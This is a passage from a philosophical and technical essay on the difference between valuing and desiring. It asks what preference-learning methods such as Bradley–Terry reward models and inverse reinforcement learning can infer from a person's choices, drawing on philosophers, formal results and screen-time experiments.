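Bratman used a related gap to argue against Street in a 2012 paper on the "problem of alignment", his term for the fit between constructivism and the philosophy of action. In Mitchell-Yellin's account of the argument, Street holds that a person's reasons follow from a standpoint made up of her judgments about reasons. According to Bratman, someone who makes such a judgment is committed to thinking that others in the same position would be mistaken to judge differently, and to hoping that they will come to agree.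 Yet some attitudes that organise people's lives carry no such commitment.

Bratman borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man must choose between staying with his sick mother and leaving to join the Free French. If he leaves, he need not think another young man in his situation would be wrong to stay. He has made a choice about his own life, and that choice then shapes what he counts as a reason. Love is similar. A parent who gets up early to see her children before school does not think the neighbours are mistaken not to love her children as she does. If commitments like these help make up a person's standpoint, and they are not judgments, then Street's account of the standpoint is incomplete.

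Mitchell-Yellin's reply starts with the ascetic. An ascetic who judges his way of life worthwhile is committed to thinking that nobody should judge it worthless or prevent others from living it, but not that anyone else should take it up. Sartre's student is in much the same position, since he presumably expects others to respect his decision and would defend it if his family protested. In practice, then, people who judge something valuable demand no more of others than people who choose or love it. The one further commitment is that others would be wrong to judge the opposite, but this concerns what others should believe, not how they should live.

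He then separates judging something valuable from valuing it. On an account he takes from Scheffler, valuing requires emotional attunement and motivation as well as judgment. He values the life of an academic philosopher, but he does not think that someone like him who chose the mountaintop would be making a mistake. So he proposes that a person's standpoint consists of the evaluative judgments that are part of her valuing something, not every favourable judgment she makes. Street can then still hold that the standpoint is made of judgments, while allowing that two people may reasonably organise their lives around different things.

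The reply seems to answer the objection that judgments demand too much of others, but it is less clear that it leaves Street's theory unchanged. A mother and her neighbour may agree that the mother's children are delightful and deserve every kindness. If only the mother has reason to get up early, that is because she loves them. On Mitchell-Yellin's proposal, her love also brings her judgment about the children into her standpoint. Her reason then depends partly on something other than a judgment.

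Street can also answer that a reason, in her theory, is always a reason *for a particular person*. The mother can judge that her children's breakfast is a reason for her to get up without judging that it is a reason for the neighbour. A referee for Mitchell-Yellin's paper suggested a similar defence based on values that are relative to the person. That defence would make Bratman's objection more damaging to Watson, who speaks of what is good, than to Street. The mother's love might still explain why she makes the judgment, as might her upbringing, but Street never claimed that judgments have no causes.

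### Barak and Huckleberry Finn

Jahn and Beck constructed a case in which nearly every sign of valuing disappears. Barak has a long relationship with Abby. For years he works to resolve tensions, shares in her ups and downs, and gives weight to her needs when he makes decisions. Then his health declines, he loses touch with friends, and he becomes seriously depressed. He stops doing and feeling almost all of these things, but if asked, he still sincerely says that he values the relationship.

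Smith can say that he does. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Smith draws on Michael Stocker's observation that a person in despair may see all the good to be won and lack the will to pursue it. Smith concludes that someone who judges an action desirable either has some motivation to do it or is irrational, and he treats depression as a condition that can break the connection between judgment and motivation. Barak's judgment can therefore survive the loss of his motivation. Watson would probably agree, but he adds that a supposed value is disconfirmed if the person is never inclined to act on it in appropriate circumstances. A severe depression is presumably not an appropriate circumstance, although this would be hard to maintain if the depression lasted for thirty years.

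Whether Barak still values comforting Abby, on the accounts that rely on desires, depends on the details of his case. He may well wish that he still wanted to comfort her, and on Lewis's formula that wish is enough for valuing. It is not enough for a second-order volition, because, as Frankfurt points out, a person can want a desire to move him to act only if he already has that desire, and Barak's may be gone. Bratman also requires a present desire. Scheffler's list gives no clear answer, because Barak still has the belief it requires but has lost nearly everything else on it.

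Jahn and Beck use the case to separate two views of valuing. On the *surface account*, to value something is just to have, to a sufficient degree, the dispositions to act, feel and deliberate that are characteristic of valuing it. On the *layer account*, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable. That state usually causes the dispositions, so they are evidence of valuing but not part of it. A surface theorist will say that Barak no longer values his partnership. A layer theorist can say that he does, and can cite his sincere assertion as evidence that the underlying state remains.

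One might object that depression only masks Barak's dispositions, as packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. If a drug cured him and all his old concern for Abby returned, we might say that he had valued the partnership throughout. Jahn and Beck answer that a disposition to give weight to Abby's needs is different from a disposition to do so *when not depressed*, and that only the first is essential to valuing on their version of the surface account. They admit that people can dispute which dispositions matter. A less demanding surface theorist could accept the objection and say that Barak values the partnership as long as he could recover.

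Most theories of valuing do not specify which of the two views they support. Scheffler says only that valuing "involves" his four elements, which could mean that they make up valuing or that they usually accompany it. Jahn and Beck do not choose either, but they compare the question to a debate about belief. They use the example of a teacher who says that boys and girls can be equally good at maths but consistently underestimates the girls. If belief is a pattern of dispositions, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds, she partly believes what she says. If it is a stored mental representation, she may have two conflicting ones, one guiding her speech and the other her treatment of pupils. Jahn and Beck think that the choice depends largely on what we want to use the concept for. The representational view may offer deeper explanations of behaviour. The dispositional view encourages people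 to examine how they act and feel before they announce what they believe, and the same would hold for what they value.

This choice matters for preference learning. If the surface account is correct, a complete enough record of what Mara does, feels and considers would settle what she values, because there would be nothing further to discover. Even a complete record could mislead on the layer account. But no app has such a record. A viewing log covers her behaviour in one setting and contains little about her emotions or deliberation.

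Huckleberry Finn's case is nearly the reverse of Barak's. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck accepts what his town taught him, that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets out to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaways question him, he lies to protect Jim, and afterwards he believes that he did wrong because he was too weak to do right. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves moral credit anyway. On her reading, he helps Jim because he has come to see him as a fellow human being, although he never concludes that he ought to help.

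If valuing Jim's freedom requires judging it good, Huck does not seem to value it. Watson can partly avoid this conclusion because he holds that some attitudes that sound like values are only products of upbringing, such as a person's recoil from divorce when she no longer sees any justification for staying married. To a modern reader, Huck's conscience looks like one of these attitudes. But unlike the person in Watson's example, Huck has no judgment of his own that opposes his upbringing, only his sympathy for Jim. He also does not seem to want to be moved by that sympathy, since he reproaches himself for it, so Frankfurt's and Lewis's accounts do not show that he values Jim's freedom either. Nor does he have a policy of acting on his sympathy.

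Street's account is harder to apply. Huck judges that helping Jim is *morally wrong*, which is different from judging that he has no reason to help. He remembers Jim's kindness and may experience it as counting in favour of loyalty even while he condemns himself. If such an experience is enough for valuing, as some of Street's later remarks suggest, Huck values Jim. If valuing requires a judgment, whether he values Jim depends on whether he has ever judged that he has a reason to help him.

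Accounts that give more weight to dispositions can more easily credit Huck with valuing Jim's freedom. His attachment to Jim has two of Hubin's marks of a value, since it lasts and explains much of what he does. He also has at least two of Scheffler's four elements, because he is emotionally vulnerable to what happens to Jim and gives weight to Jim's needs in his decisions. Scheffler allows that philosophers who do not share his other views could drop the belief element from his list. A surface theorist could say that Huck values Jim's freedom to a considerable degree, whatever Huck says about it.

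Huck's concern would show up in records of behaviour but not in statements, and the reverse would be true of Barak's. But if Huck's conduct can reveal what he values in spite of his judgment, we need to explain why Mara's viewing does not reveal that she values the clips, since she too repeatedly acts against her judgment.

The best answer seems to be that Huck's concern for Jim appears in many parts of his life. He lies for Jim, feels ashamed after playing a cruel trick on him, apologises, and keeps returning to Jim's kindness when he tries to decide what to do. Mara feels drawn to the clips when she is in bed with her phone, but she makes no plans around them and would not grieve if the company closed. An observer who saw the whole of both lives could tell the cases apart without relying on what either of them says, but a log from one app would not be enough, because it would contain a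 single type of act, however many times she performed it.

### Whether a desire already evaluates its object

These comparisons assume that a person can want something without seeing anything in its favour. Elizabeth Anscombe questioned this in *Intention* (1957). She argued that if a man says he wants a saucer of mud for no further purpose, we cannot make sense of this as wanting unless he can say what is desirable about having it. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argued that desire in one common sense is a matter of attention. If someone wants a new computer in this sense, its features keep striking him as reasons to buy it, even if he has concluded that he does not need one.

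If they are right, desiring something involves seeing it as worthwhile, so Mara's urge has something in common with valuing. When she sees the thumbnail, the clip seems to her worth watching. Watson denies that desires always involve this, since he thinks that they are "mute on the question of what is good". He concedes that, apart from passing impulses, people may rarely desire something that has nothing at all to be said for it, because satisfying a desire usually brings some pleasure. But he is not sure that he needs to concede even this. A man who satisfies a desire he thinks evil may be too anxious to enjoy it, and it is not obvious that pleasure in a worthless thing is good.

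The contrast between valuing and desiring is partly one of degree. A consideration can strike someone more or less strongly, and she can be more or less inclined to accept it. Several of the accounts allow for degrees, since dispositions can be stronger or weaker and Hubin describes values as *relatively* enduring and *relatively* central. But degree does not explain the case of Scanlon's computer buyer, who has rejected the apparent reasons even though they still strike him as before. Someone who has measured two lines and knows that they are equal may still see one as longer, without believing even weakly that they differ. The clip can likewise look worth watching to Mara while she judges that it is not, and stronger prompting from the app would not turn that appearance into a judgment.

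Desires can also temporarily affect judgments. Watson describes people who call something worthwhile while they want it but think otherwise before and after. He distinguishes them from people who value a good meal when they are hungry, because these people still think it worthwhile when they are full. By that standard, Mara's late-night judgment that one more clip is worth it is good evidence of what she values only if she still agrees with it at breakfast.

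The table sets out what each account implies for an observer who wants to know whether a person values something.

| Account of valuing | Good evidence that she values it | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Watson: thinking it good | She defends it as worthwhile when calm and would count giving it up as a loss | How often or how eagerly she pursues it |
| Smith and Street: believing or judging that she has reason | She cites facts that count in its favour and sees some reason to take the necessary means | Choices that she makes without seeing any reason for them |
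| Frankfurt and Lewis: wanting to want it | She tries to strengthen or protect her desire for it, or wishes that she felt one | Giving in to the desire |
| Bratman: a desire plus a policy | She wants it and regularly treats it as a justification when she plans | A single choice, or praise for something she does not want |
| Scheffler: four elements | She believes it is valuable, is emotionally affected by what happens to it, thinks those feelings fitting, and gives it weight in decisions | Praise without feeling |
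| Hubin: a lasting, stable and central concern | Her concern survives reflection and explains many of her other wants | A whim, or a strong craving that she rejects |
| Surface account in Jahn and Beck | A broad pattern in how she acts, feels and deliberates, which is what her valuing consists in | A sincere statement with little else to support it |
| Layer account in Jahn and Beck | A sincere statement, or the same broad pattern as a sign of the underlying state | The absence of the pattern when illness could explain it |

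## What can be inferred from choices: formal results

Since the 1930s, economists have studied how much an observer can learn from a person's choices alone. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people buy, without assumptions about their minds. If a shopper takes tea when she could have had coffee, she reveals a preference for tea, and she is inconsistent if she takes coffee on another day when she could have had tea. Later theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's from 1944, show that if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, an economist can describe her as maximising a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number.

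The theory does not require the shopper to want what she buys, and Amartya Sen based an objection on this in "Rational Fools" (1977). He argued that people sometimes act from *commitment*, choosing what they think they should even though they expect another available option to leave them better off. In one of his examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair, but admits that he would have taken the small one himself. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he has the apple he would have chosen. The complaint makes sense if the first boy wanted the large apple but would have taken the small one out of fairness.

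The boy would do what he thinks he ought to do rather than what he wants, whereas Mara does what she wants despite thinking she has reason to do otherwise. An economist could record both choices as preferences. Some economists avoid Sen's objection by using "preference" only as a name for a pattern of choice, which is often enough to predict what people will buy. But anyone who wants to infer what Mara values from her preferences in this sense needs a further premise that connects the two.

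*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly calls preference a "thin" concept. Saying that someone prefers an option may mean that she is disposed to choose it, likes it more than the alternative, or judges it better all things considered. Her reasons for choosing it may include desires, evaluative judgments and acts of will. Suppose three people choose a documentary about the Ottoman Empire over a comedy. One is in the mood for battle scenes, another judges the documentary well made, and the third is keeping a resolution to learn some history. If a streaming service next offers them a dull but informative lecture on the Ottomans, only the third is likely to want it. A system given only their first choices will struggle to predict this.

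### Turning choices into scores

Samuelson's shopper always takes the tea. Most people vary, and engineers use the Bradley–Terry model to turn varying choices into scores. The model gives each option a fixed score, r. On each occasion chance adds a random amount to each score, and the person picks the option with the higher total. She therefore picks A over B whenever r(A) − r(B) is greater than the random amount added to B minus the random amount added to A. If the random amounts follow what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, the difference between them follows a logistic distribution, and the probability that she picks A is

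P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

When the scores are equal, she picks A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A, so it can be calculated from how often she picks A. Engineers fit a reward model by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

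A reward model's predicted probability that a rater will prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt would change no probability, so the model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The same work describes the score as representing whatever aspects of a response the rater was using, so if Mara picks a clip because of an urge, the score represents that urge.

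*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's other assumptions, including that preferences are transitive and that it makes no difference who is choosing. Engineers can relax these with more flexible models. But according to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), comparison data encode the probability that people choose one option over another in a given context. Even a perfect model of Mara's comparisons would reproduce how often she picks clips without explaining why.

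### Choices that lead to other choices

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to sequences of choices. An action's score is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the person expects to follow. Algorithms usually assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they take an action more often the higher its score is relative to the alternatives. A noisily rational person makes mistakes at random and seldom makes large ones. Someone who gives in to the same temptation every night is making a systematic mistake, but an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality will treat each lapse as evidence that she is getting what she wants.

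The method works well where people mostly want what they think is worth having. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Presumably most drivers who like quick routes also endorse that preference.

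The degeneracy that Ng and Russell pointed out remains even if someone is noisily rational. Rawat and Rust give a trivial reward function that always fits, which sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Suppose Mara often deletes her video app on Sunday evenings so that she will sleep better during the week. Under the trivial reward function, she deletes it because she likes deleting apps, and what happens afterwards makes no difference to her. The two explanations predict the same behaviour until her circumstances change. If the company let people watch the clips in a browser, Mara would stop deleting the app because doing so would no longer help her sleep, whereas someone who simply liked deleting apps would carry on.

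It would therefore help to observe her in both situations. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that an observer with only one environment cannot rule out this kind of reshaping, or any change to the rewards in situations the person never reaches. These results assume that the observer already knows how the person gets from rewards to actions, but with Mara the observer needs to find that out too.

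### Two people with the same record

Suppose Mara's app also offers long essays, and in the evening she and Ben, another user, each pick clips over an essay 80% of the time. The odds are four to one, so the Bradley–Terry model gives each of them a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of clips.

In this example with stipulated numbers, Ben values the clips more than the essay by 1.39 and feels no special urge to watch them. Mara values the essay more by 1, but she has an urge of 2.39 towards the clips, which leaves the same net gap of 1.39. Recording more evenings would make the estimate of 1.39 more precise but would not distinguish Mara from Ben.

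Now suppose the app asks them each morning, when the urge has no effect, what it should open with that night.

| | Ben | Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in value | 1.39 in favour of clips | 1 in favour of the essay |
| Urge towards clips in the evening | 0 | 2.39 |
| Net gap in the evening, in favour of clips | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Picks clips in the evening | 80% | 80% |
| Picks the essay in the morning | 20% | 73% |

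The morning choices separate them clearly, but the size of Mara's urge is less certain than it appears in the table. If her choices are half as noisy in the morning as at night, a difference in value of 0.5 would produce the same 73%, and the estimate of her urge would fall to 1.89. She may also choose badly in the morning, for example because she forgets how tired she will be by ten at night.

Even without these complications, the morning choices would show only what Mara chooses when calm. She might pick the essay because she wants to feel like someone who reads essays, even though she thinks this is no reason to read one. Or she might pick it from habit because it is at the top of the list. Neither would amount to valuing it in Street's sense. The app's record does not show whether she took any fact to count in favour of reading the essay, such as that it would help her understand a war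 she keeps hearing about.

### Impulse and reflection in one dataset

Engineers seldom know which choices people made on reflection. Suppose that half of Mara's recorded choices are impulsive and half are reflective. She picks clips over the essay 90% of the time on impulse and 30% on reflection, which makes 60% overall. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the whole record scores clips higher than the essay by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, although on reflection she favours the essay by more than two to one.

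The ranking depends on when the app collects its data. At these rates, clips rank first if more than a third of the recorded choices are impulsive. The company could reverse Mara's apparent preference by offering her the choice at midnight instead of at noon, without changing what she values.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the model, including who is choosing, what criterion they are applying, and various kinds of irrationality. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on choices with hidden context ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people choose an option over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to come up. With two options, the model ranks the more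 frequent choice first. With three or more, it can rank clips first even if most of Mara's choices are reflective.

Suppose she reflects 60% of the time, and then prefers the essay to clips and clips to the news. The other 40% of the time she acts on impulse, and prefers clips to the news and the news to the essay. She then picks the essay over each alternative 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. Clips beat the essay only 40% of the time but always beat the news, so they average 70% and the fitted model ranks them first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this to a known fault of the Borda count, a voting rule that can pass over an option that would beat every other head to head.

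As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They used a dataset in which some raters had looked for helpful and honest answers and others for answers that refused harmful requests. The method detected the conflict between the two criteria without information about which one each rater was using. If a model gave a wide range of scores to Mara's essay, an engineer could tell that something unrecorded was affecting her choices, but not which choices she endorses.

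*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) identifies what further data would be needed to interpret disagreement in anonymous forced choices, where each record shows only which of two options somebody picked. Such data determine the average direction of preference but not what lies behind it. An even split could mean that everyone is choosing at random, that two equal camps firmly disagree, or that nobody has a preference but everyone had to answer. Asking the same people twice shows how much of the disagreement persists, and letting people abstain shows how many have no preference either way.

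Saravanan and colleagues use their formula for differences between people, but it can also be applied to Mara's two states of mind. If she chooses clips 90% of the time in one state and 30% in the other, and is in each state equally often, two choices on unrelated occasions will differ 48% of the time. Two choices in a single sitting, while she stays either impulsive or reflective, will differ only 30% of the time. The gap of 18 percentage points shows that her probability of choosing clips varies between sittings. An engineer who compared only choices made weeks apart and treated her as one stable type would take her for an unreliable rater, and might average away the conflict that matters.

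Recovering a person's separate sets of preferences in full is harder. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) notes that different distributions over preferences can generate the same random choices, whether the variation is within one person or between people. It shows that only one distribution can generate the choices if everyone's preferences belong to a narrow family that adds one parameter to standard expected utility, but that this uniqueness fails for a somewhat broader family. An economist therefore has to know a good deal about the form of people's preferences before inferring how they are distributed.

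### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

To explain Mara's choices, an observer has to work out both what she is after and how that leads to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent the first as a reward function and the second as a *planner*. A planner takes a reward function and produces a *policy*, which specifies what the person does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so a shortage of data is not a problem.

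Their first theorem has a one-line proof. Any reward function at all fits the policy, given a suitable planner, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce that policy regardless. Mara's behaviour fits a woman who values essays and gives in to urges. It equally fits the following three characters:

- a woman who wants exactly what she does at each moment, and does it;
- a woman who wants nothing and follows a fixed routine;
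- a woman who wants the opposite of what she does at each moment and always picks the worst option by her own lights.

These three explanations look contrived, but scientists' usual preference for simpler explanations does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would output it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description. The three explanations add only a few lines of code to that description, so they are among the simplest that fit.

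Simplicity also fails to rule out the reverse of a sensible explanation. Suppose the sensible account of Mara combines a preference for essays with a planner that often gives in to urges. We can reverse both her preferences and how the planner uses them, which makes the program barely longer. On the reversed account, she prefers clips but tries to avoid them, and fairly often succeeds. Both accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no further observation could favour one over the other.

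Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. As evidence, they point out that people disagree about what is rational and change their minds about it. Their proofs also rely on a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character long. Even without the conjecture, the reversed account is enough to show that simplicity cannot determine whether Mara prefers essays or clips.

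Asking Mara would not by itself settle the matter. In the formal setting, a policy could cover everything she does, including what she says, and the perverse woman on the list would give the same answers. To learn Mara's judgments from her answers, we would have to assume that her sincere statements usually express them. This assumption seems very reasonable, but it does not follow from the record.

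People judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* that they did not learn from observation. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An AI system would need some of them too, but they are hard to choose well if a person's reasons depend on what that person values. An engineer who assumed that late-night viewing is a mistake would be right about Mara but wrong about Ben, who thinks the clips are worth his time.

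It is also hard to tell from someone's choices whether she is weighing her options at all. In a procedure that the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972, a shopper picks a feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) notes that the resulting choices always fit a model in which the shopper maximises a utility function that varies at random. An economist could therefore attribute precise values to a shopper who was only eliminating options one feature at a time.

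### What extra assumptions make possible

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests assuming that people make rational use of limited time and attention. This would count heavily against interpreting the woman as someone who always picks the worst option, and it would give more weight to choices made after longer thought. The assumption is also normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It connects a person's preferences with what she would do if she were more thoughtful and informed, but a thoughtful person may still have desires that she disowns.

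Other researchers model particular weaknesses. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) allowed for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a steep preference for what is immediately available. A hyperbolic discounter might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. Their algorithm calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases are, given what the person did.

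Evans and colleagues tested their algorithm, which accounts for temptation, on a simulated person looking for a meal in a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. In three episodes, the person ate donuts twice and went to the café once. An algorithm that ignored temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts. The new algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. On the one visit to the café, the person had taken a longer route that avoided passing close to a donut shop, which makes sense as a way to avoid temptation. Evans and colleagues also showed the three episodes to 50 people, 54% of whom thought the person preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, this is compatible with an even split. The comparison tests whether the algorithm matches human intuition, which may itself be wrong about what people value.

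Mara's deletions of the app resemble the detour, so an algorithm of this kind might correctly infer that she would rather sleep. But it treats a desire as a temptation rather than a preference only if the desire grows sharply when its object is close at hand. Some disowned desires don't grow this way. The man in Watson's example who thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work may feel them just as strongly about next month as about tonight, in which case the algorithm would count them among his preferences.

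Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, asked what a platform could learn from the length of people's visits if it sincerely wanted to make them happy. They divided the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. While the reflective part is interested, each item gives it an average value of v, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. The impulsive part insists on another item with probability p, which they call the content's *moreishness*. Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere. For a user who visits at all, they derived two formulas:

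Expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1. Ben remains interested for ten clips on average (q = 0.9) and then stops (p = 0), for a net benefit of 20. Mara loses interest after five on average (q = 0.8), but moreishness of 5/6 keeps her watching for another five. She also averages ten clips, but her net benefit is only 5. A platform that observes only the length of their visits cannot tell them apart. If it increases the moreishness of its content and changes nothing else, visits will get longer until the net benefit reaches zero, beyond which the user abruptly quits.

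A small amount of survey data would help. If Mara said she had wanted to watch five clips, the platform could estimate moreishness from the other five. It could also ask users how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if satisfaction rises with visit length and later falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

They stipulate that the reflective part's preferences are the user's actual preferences. They also assume that this part decides whether to visit the platform at all and estimates the benefit accurately. It follows that anyone who keeps coming back expects to gain from it overall. On this model, Mara's two reinstallations were considered decisions that the app was worth having, but they may have been two more lapses.

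When a platform learns from behaviour, users may also make choices to influence what it learns. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose reflective part can steer a recommendation algorithm only by deciding when to engage. If clips hold Mara's attention for twice as long as essays, she has to turn clips down more than half the time before the algorithm has an incentive to recommend essays. She might then refuse a clip that she both wants and thinks worth watching, in order to influence later recommendations. An observer who took the refusal at face value would be wrong about both her desires and her values.

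In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) combined choices with ratings. In their model, every item has some *enrichment*, the benefit the user really wants, and some *temptation*, its immediate appeal. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but the authors assume that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices. If Mara often picks clips but rates them poorly, and seldom picks essays but rates them highly, the clips are inferred to have more temptation and the essays more enrichment. On film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, their recommender did better than alternatives that ignored temptation.

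People plausibly reflect more when they rate a film than when they choose one, but they may be reflecting on many things. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether enrichment consists of stated preferences, long-term benefits or something else. One of them once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. The renter may have judged that the film was worth four hours, or only wished to be someone who had seen it. A high rating after the flight would have been compatible with either.

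## Experiments on people who choose what they do not endorse

Mara's viewing log cannot show whether she approves of her viewing, but an experimenter can see how she responds to being paid to watch less, being allowed to lock the app a day in advance, or being offered what she says she would ideally watch. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly on people using phones and news feeds, and they often find a gap between what people do and what they say they would prefer. It is harder to tell what the stated preference expresses. Someone who says she would rather watch less may be judging that she has reason to stop, or she may just have a competing desire or want to look good.

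### Limits and payments

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The analysis covers the 1,933 who finished and focuses on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so nobody could raise the current day's limit. The researchers also varied how long people had to wait before overriding a limit they had reached, from no wait to 20 minutes, and some people could not override it at all. Although nobody was paid to set limits, 89% of the group at some point set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits more than three weeks after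 the final survey. The group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group did, a reduction of 16%. The limits would have reduced use by 53 minutes a day if everyone had kept to them, but people often overrode them. About 12 of the 22 minutes went to other apps.

Like Mara's deletions of her video app, setting a limit is an attempt to frustrate a desire that the person expects to have later. On Frankfurt's account, such attempts separate the unwilling addict from the willing one. But a limit shows only that a person wants to use the app less the next day. She may want this because she takes her need for sleep as a reason to stop, or because she feels a vague guilt about screens that she would not defend if asked, like the recoil from divorce that Watson attributes to upbringing.

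Some participants may also have wanted to please the researchers, whose surveys walked them through setting limits that matched their own stated ideals. Allcott and colleagues expect that limits offered without this guidance would have had smaller effects. But a wish to please seems unlikely to explain why most people kept their limits for weeks after the surveys had stopped, or why participants were willing to give up money for them. Offered a choice between keeping the limits for three more weeks and various sums of money, participants gave up $4.20 on average, and a fifth gave up more than $10. The researchers carried out the choices of only 0.2% of participants, but people knew that their own choice might be among them.

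The researchers offered another randomly chosen group $50 for each hour by which they reduced their average daily use over three weeks, or $2.50 per hour of use avoided. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The effect is large, but it is weak evidence that people disowned the desire to use the apps, because payment gives everyone a new reason to cut back, whatever they thought of their use before. Ben, who thinks his clips are worth watching, might also give up an hour he values at $2 for $2.50.

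The comments participants made about the payment beforehand are more informative. Participants chose between the bonus scheme and fixed sums of money, and 24% said they favoured the scheme because they wanted an incentive to use their phones less, even if they might earn less, whereas Ben would have no use for such an incentive.

In the first three weeks after the payments stopped, the group that had received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group. In the next three weeks, the difference was 12 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues conclude that use is partly habit, because using the apps less now makes people want them less later. But people don't necessarily disown their habits. In *Digital addiction*, a later summary of the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out that habits can also reflect learning that benefits the user.

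Using an economic model fitted to these results, they estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time participants spent on the six apps, or 48 minutes a day. They define a self-control problem as using the apps more today than one would have chosen in advance. They are therefore comparing a person's preferences at two times and stipulating which preferences have authority, as in the model that divides a user into impulsive and reflective parts. The effect also varied widely, adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so an engineer who discounted everyone's phone use by 31% would be wrong about most of them.

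The participants were not representative of American adults, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread across most platforms. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the population, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew. They warn that overuse does not make social media harmful on balance, since people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it.

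### Regret and ideal preferences

Allcott and colleagues also asked participants how much they would ideally have changed their phone use over the previous three weeks, which comes close to measuring regret. Forty-two percent said they had used their phones the right amount, and almost everyone else said too much. Those who said too much would ideally have cut their use by 34% on average.

The average participant wanted 22% less Facebook, the same amount of email, news and maps, and slightly more music and podcasts. It is easy to profess regret about screen time, but a wish to look good does not obviously explain these differences between apps. People who mainly wanted to seem serious would probably have asked for more news.

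Even sincere regret can be about several things. Mara may regret a late night because she judges that she had reason to sleep, or only because she is tired and wishes she weren't. She may regret the last hour but not the first. Most participants thought their phones made their lives better, and only 19% thought they made them worse, so presumably much of the regret was about the amount of use rather than about using a phone at all. An algorithm would therefore be wrong to treat a regretted evening as evidence against every clip watched in it.

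Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues tested whether giving people what they would ideally want has different effects from giving them what they want now (*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, 2023). They first asked 898 people to rate 52 news posts by how much they *actually* wanted to read each article and how much they would *ideally* want to, and used the answers to train models to predict each kind of preference. They then showed 42 of the posts to 6,488 new participants, who said how likely they would be to read each article now or save it for later. From these answers, the models predicted which of ten other articles each person would most want to read, either actually or ideally.

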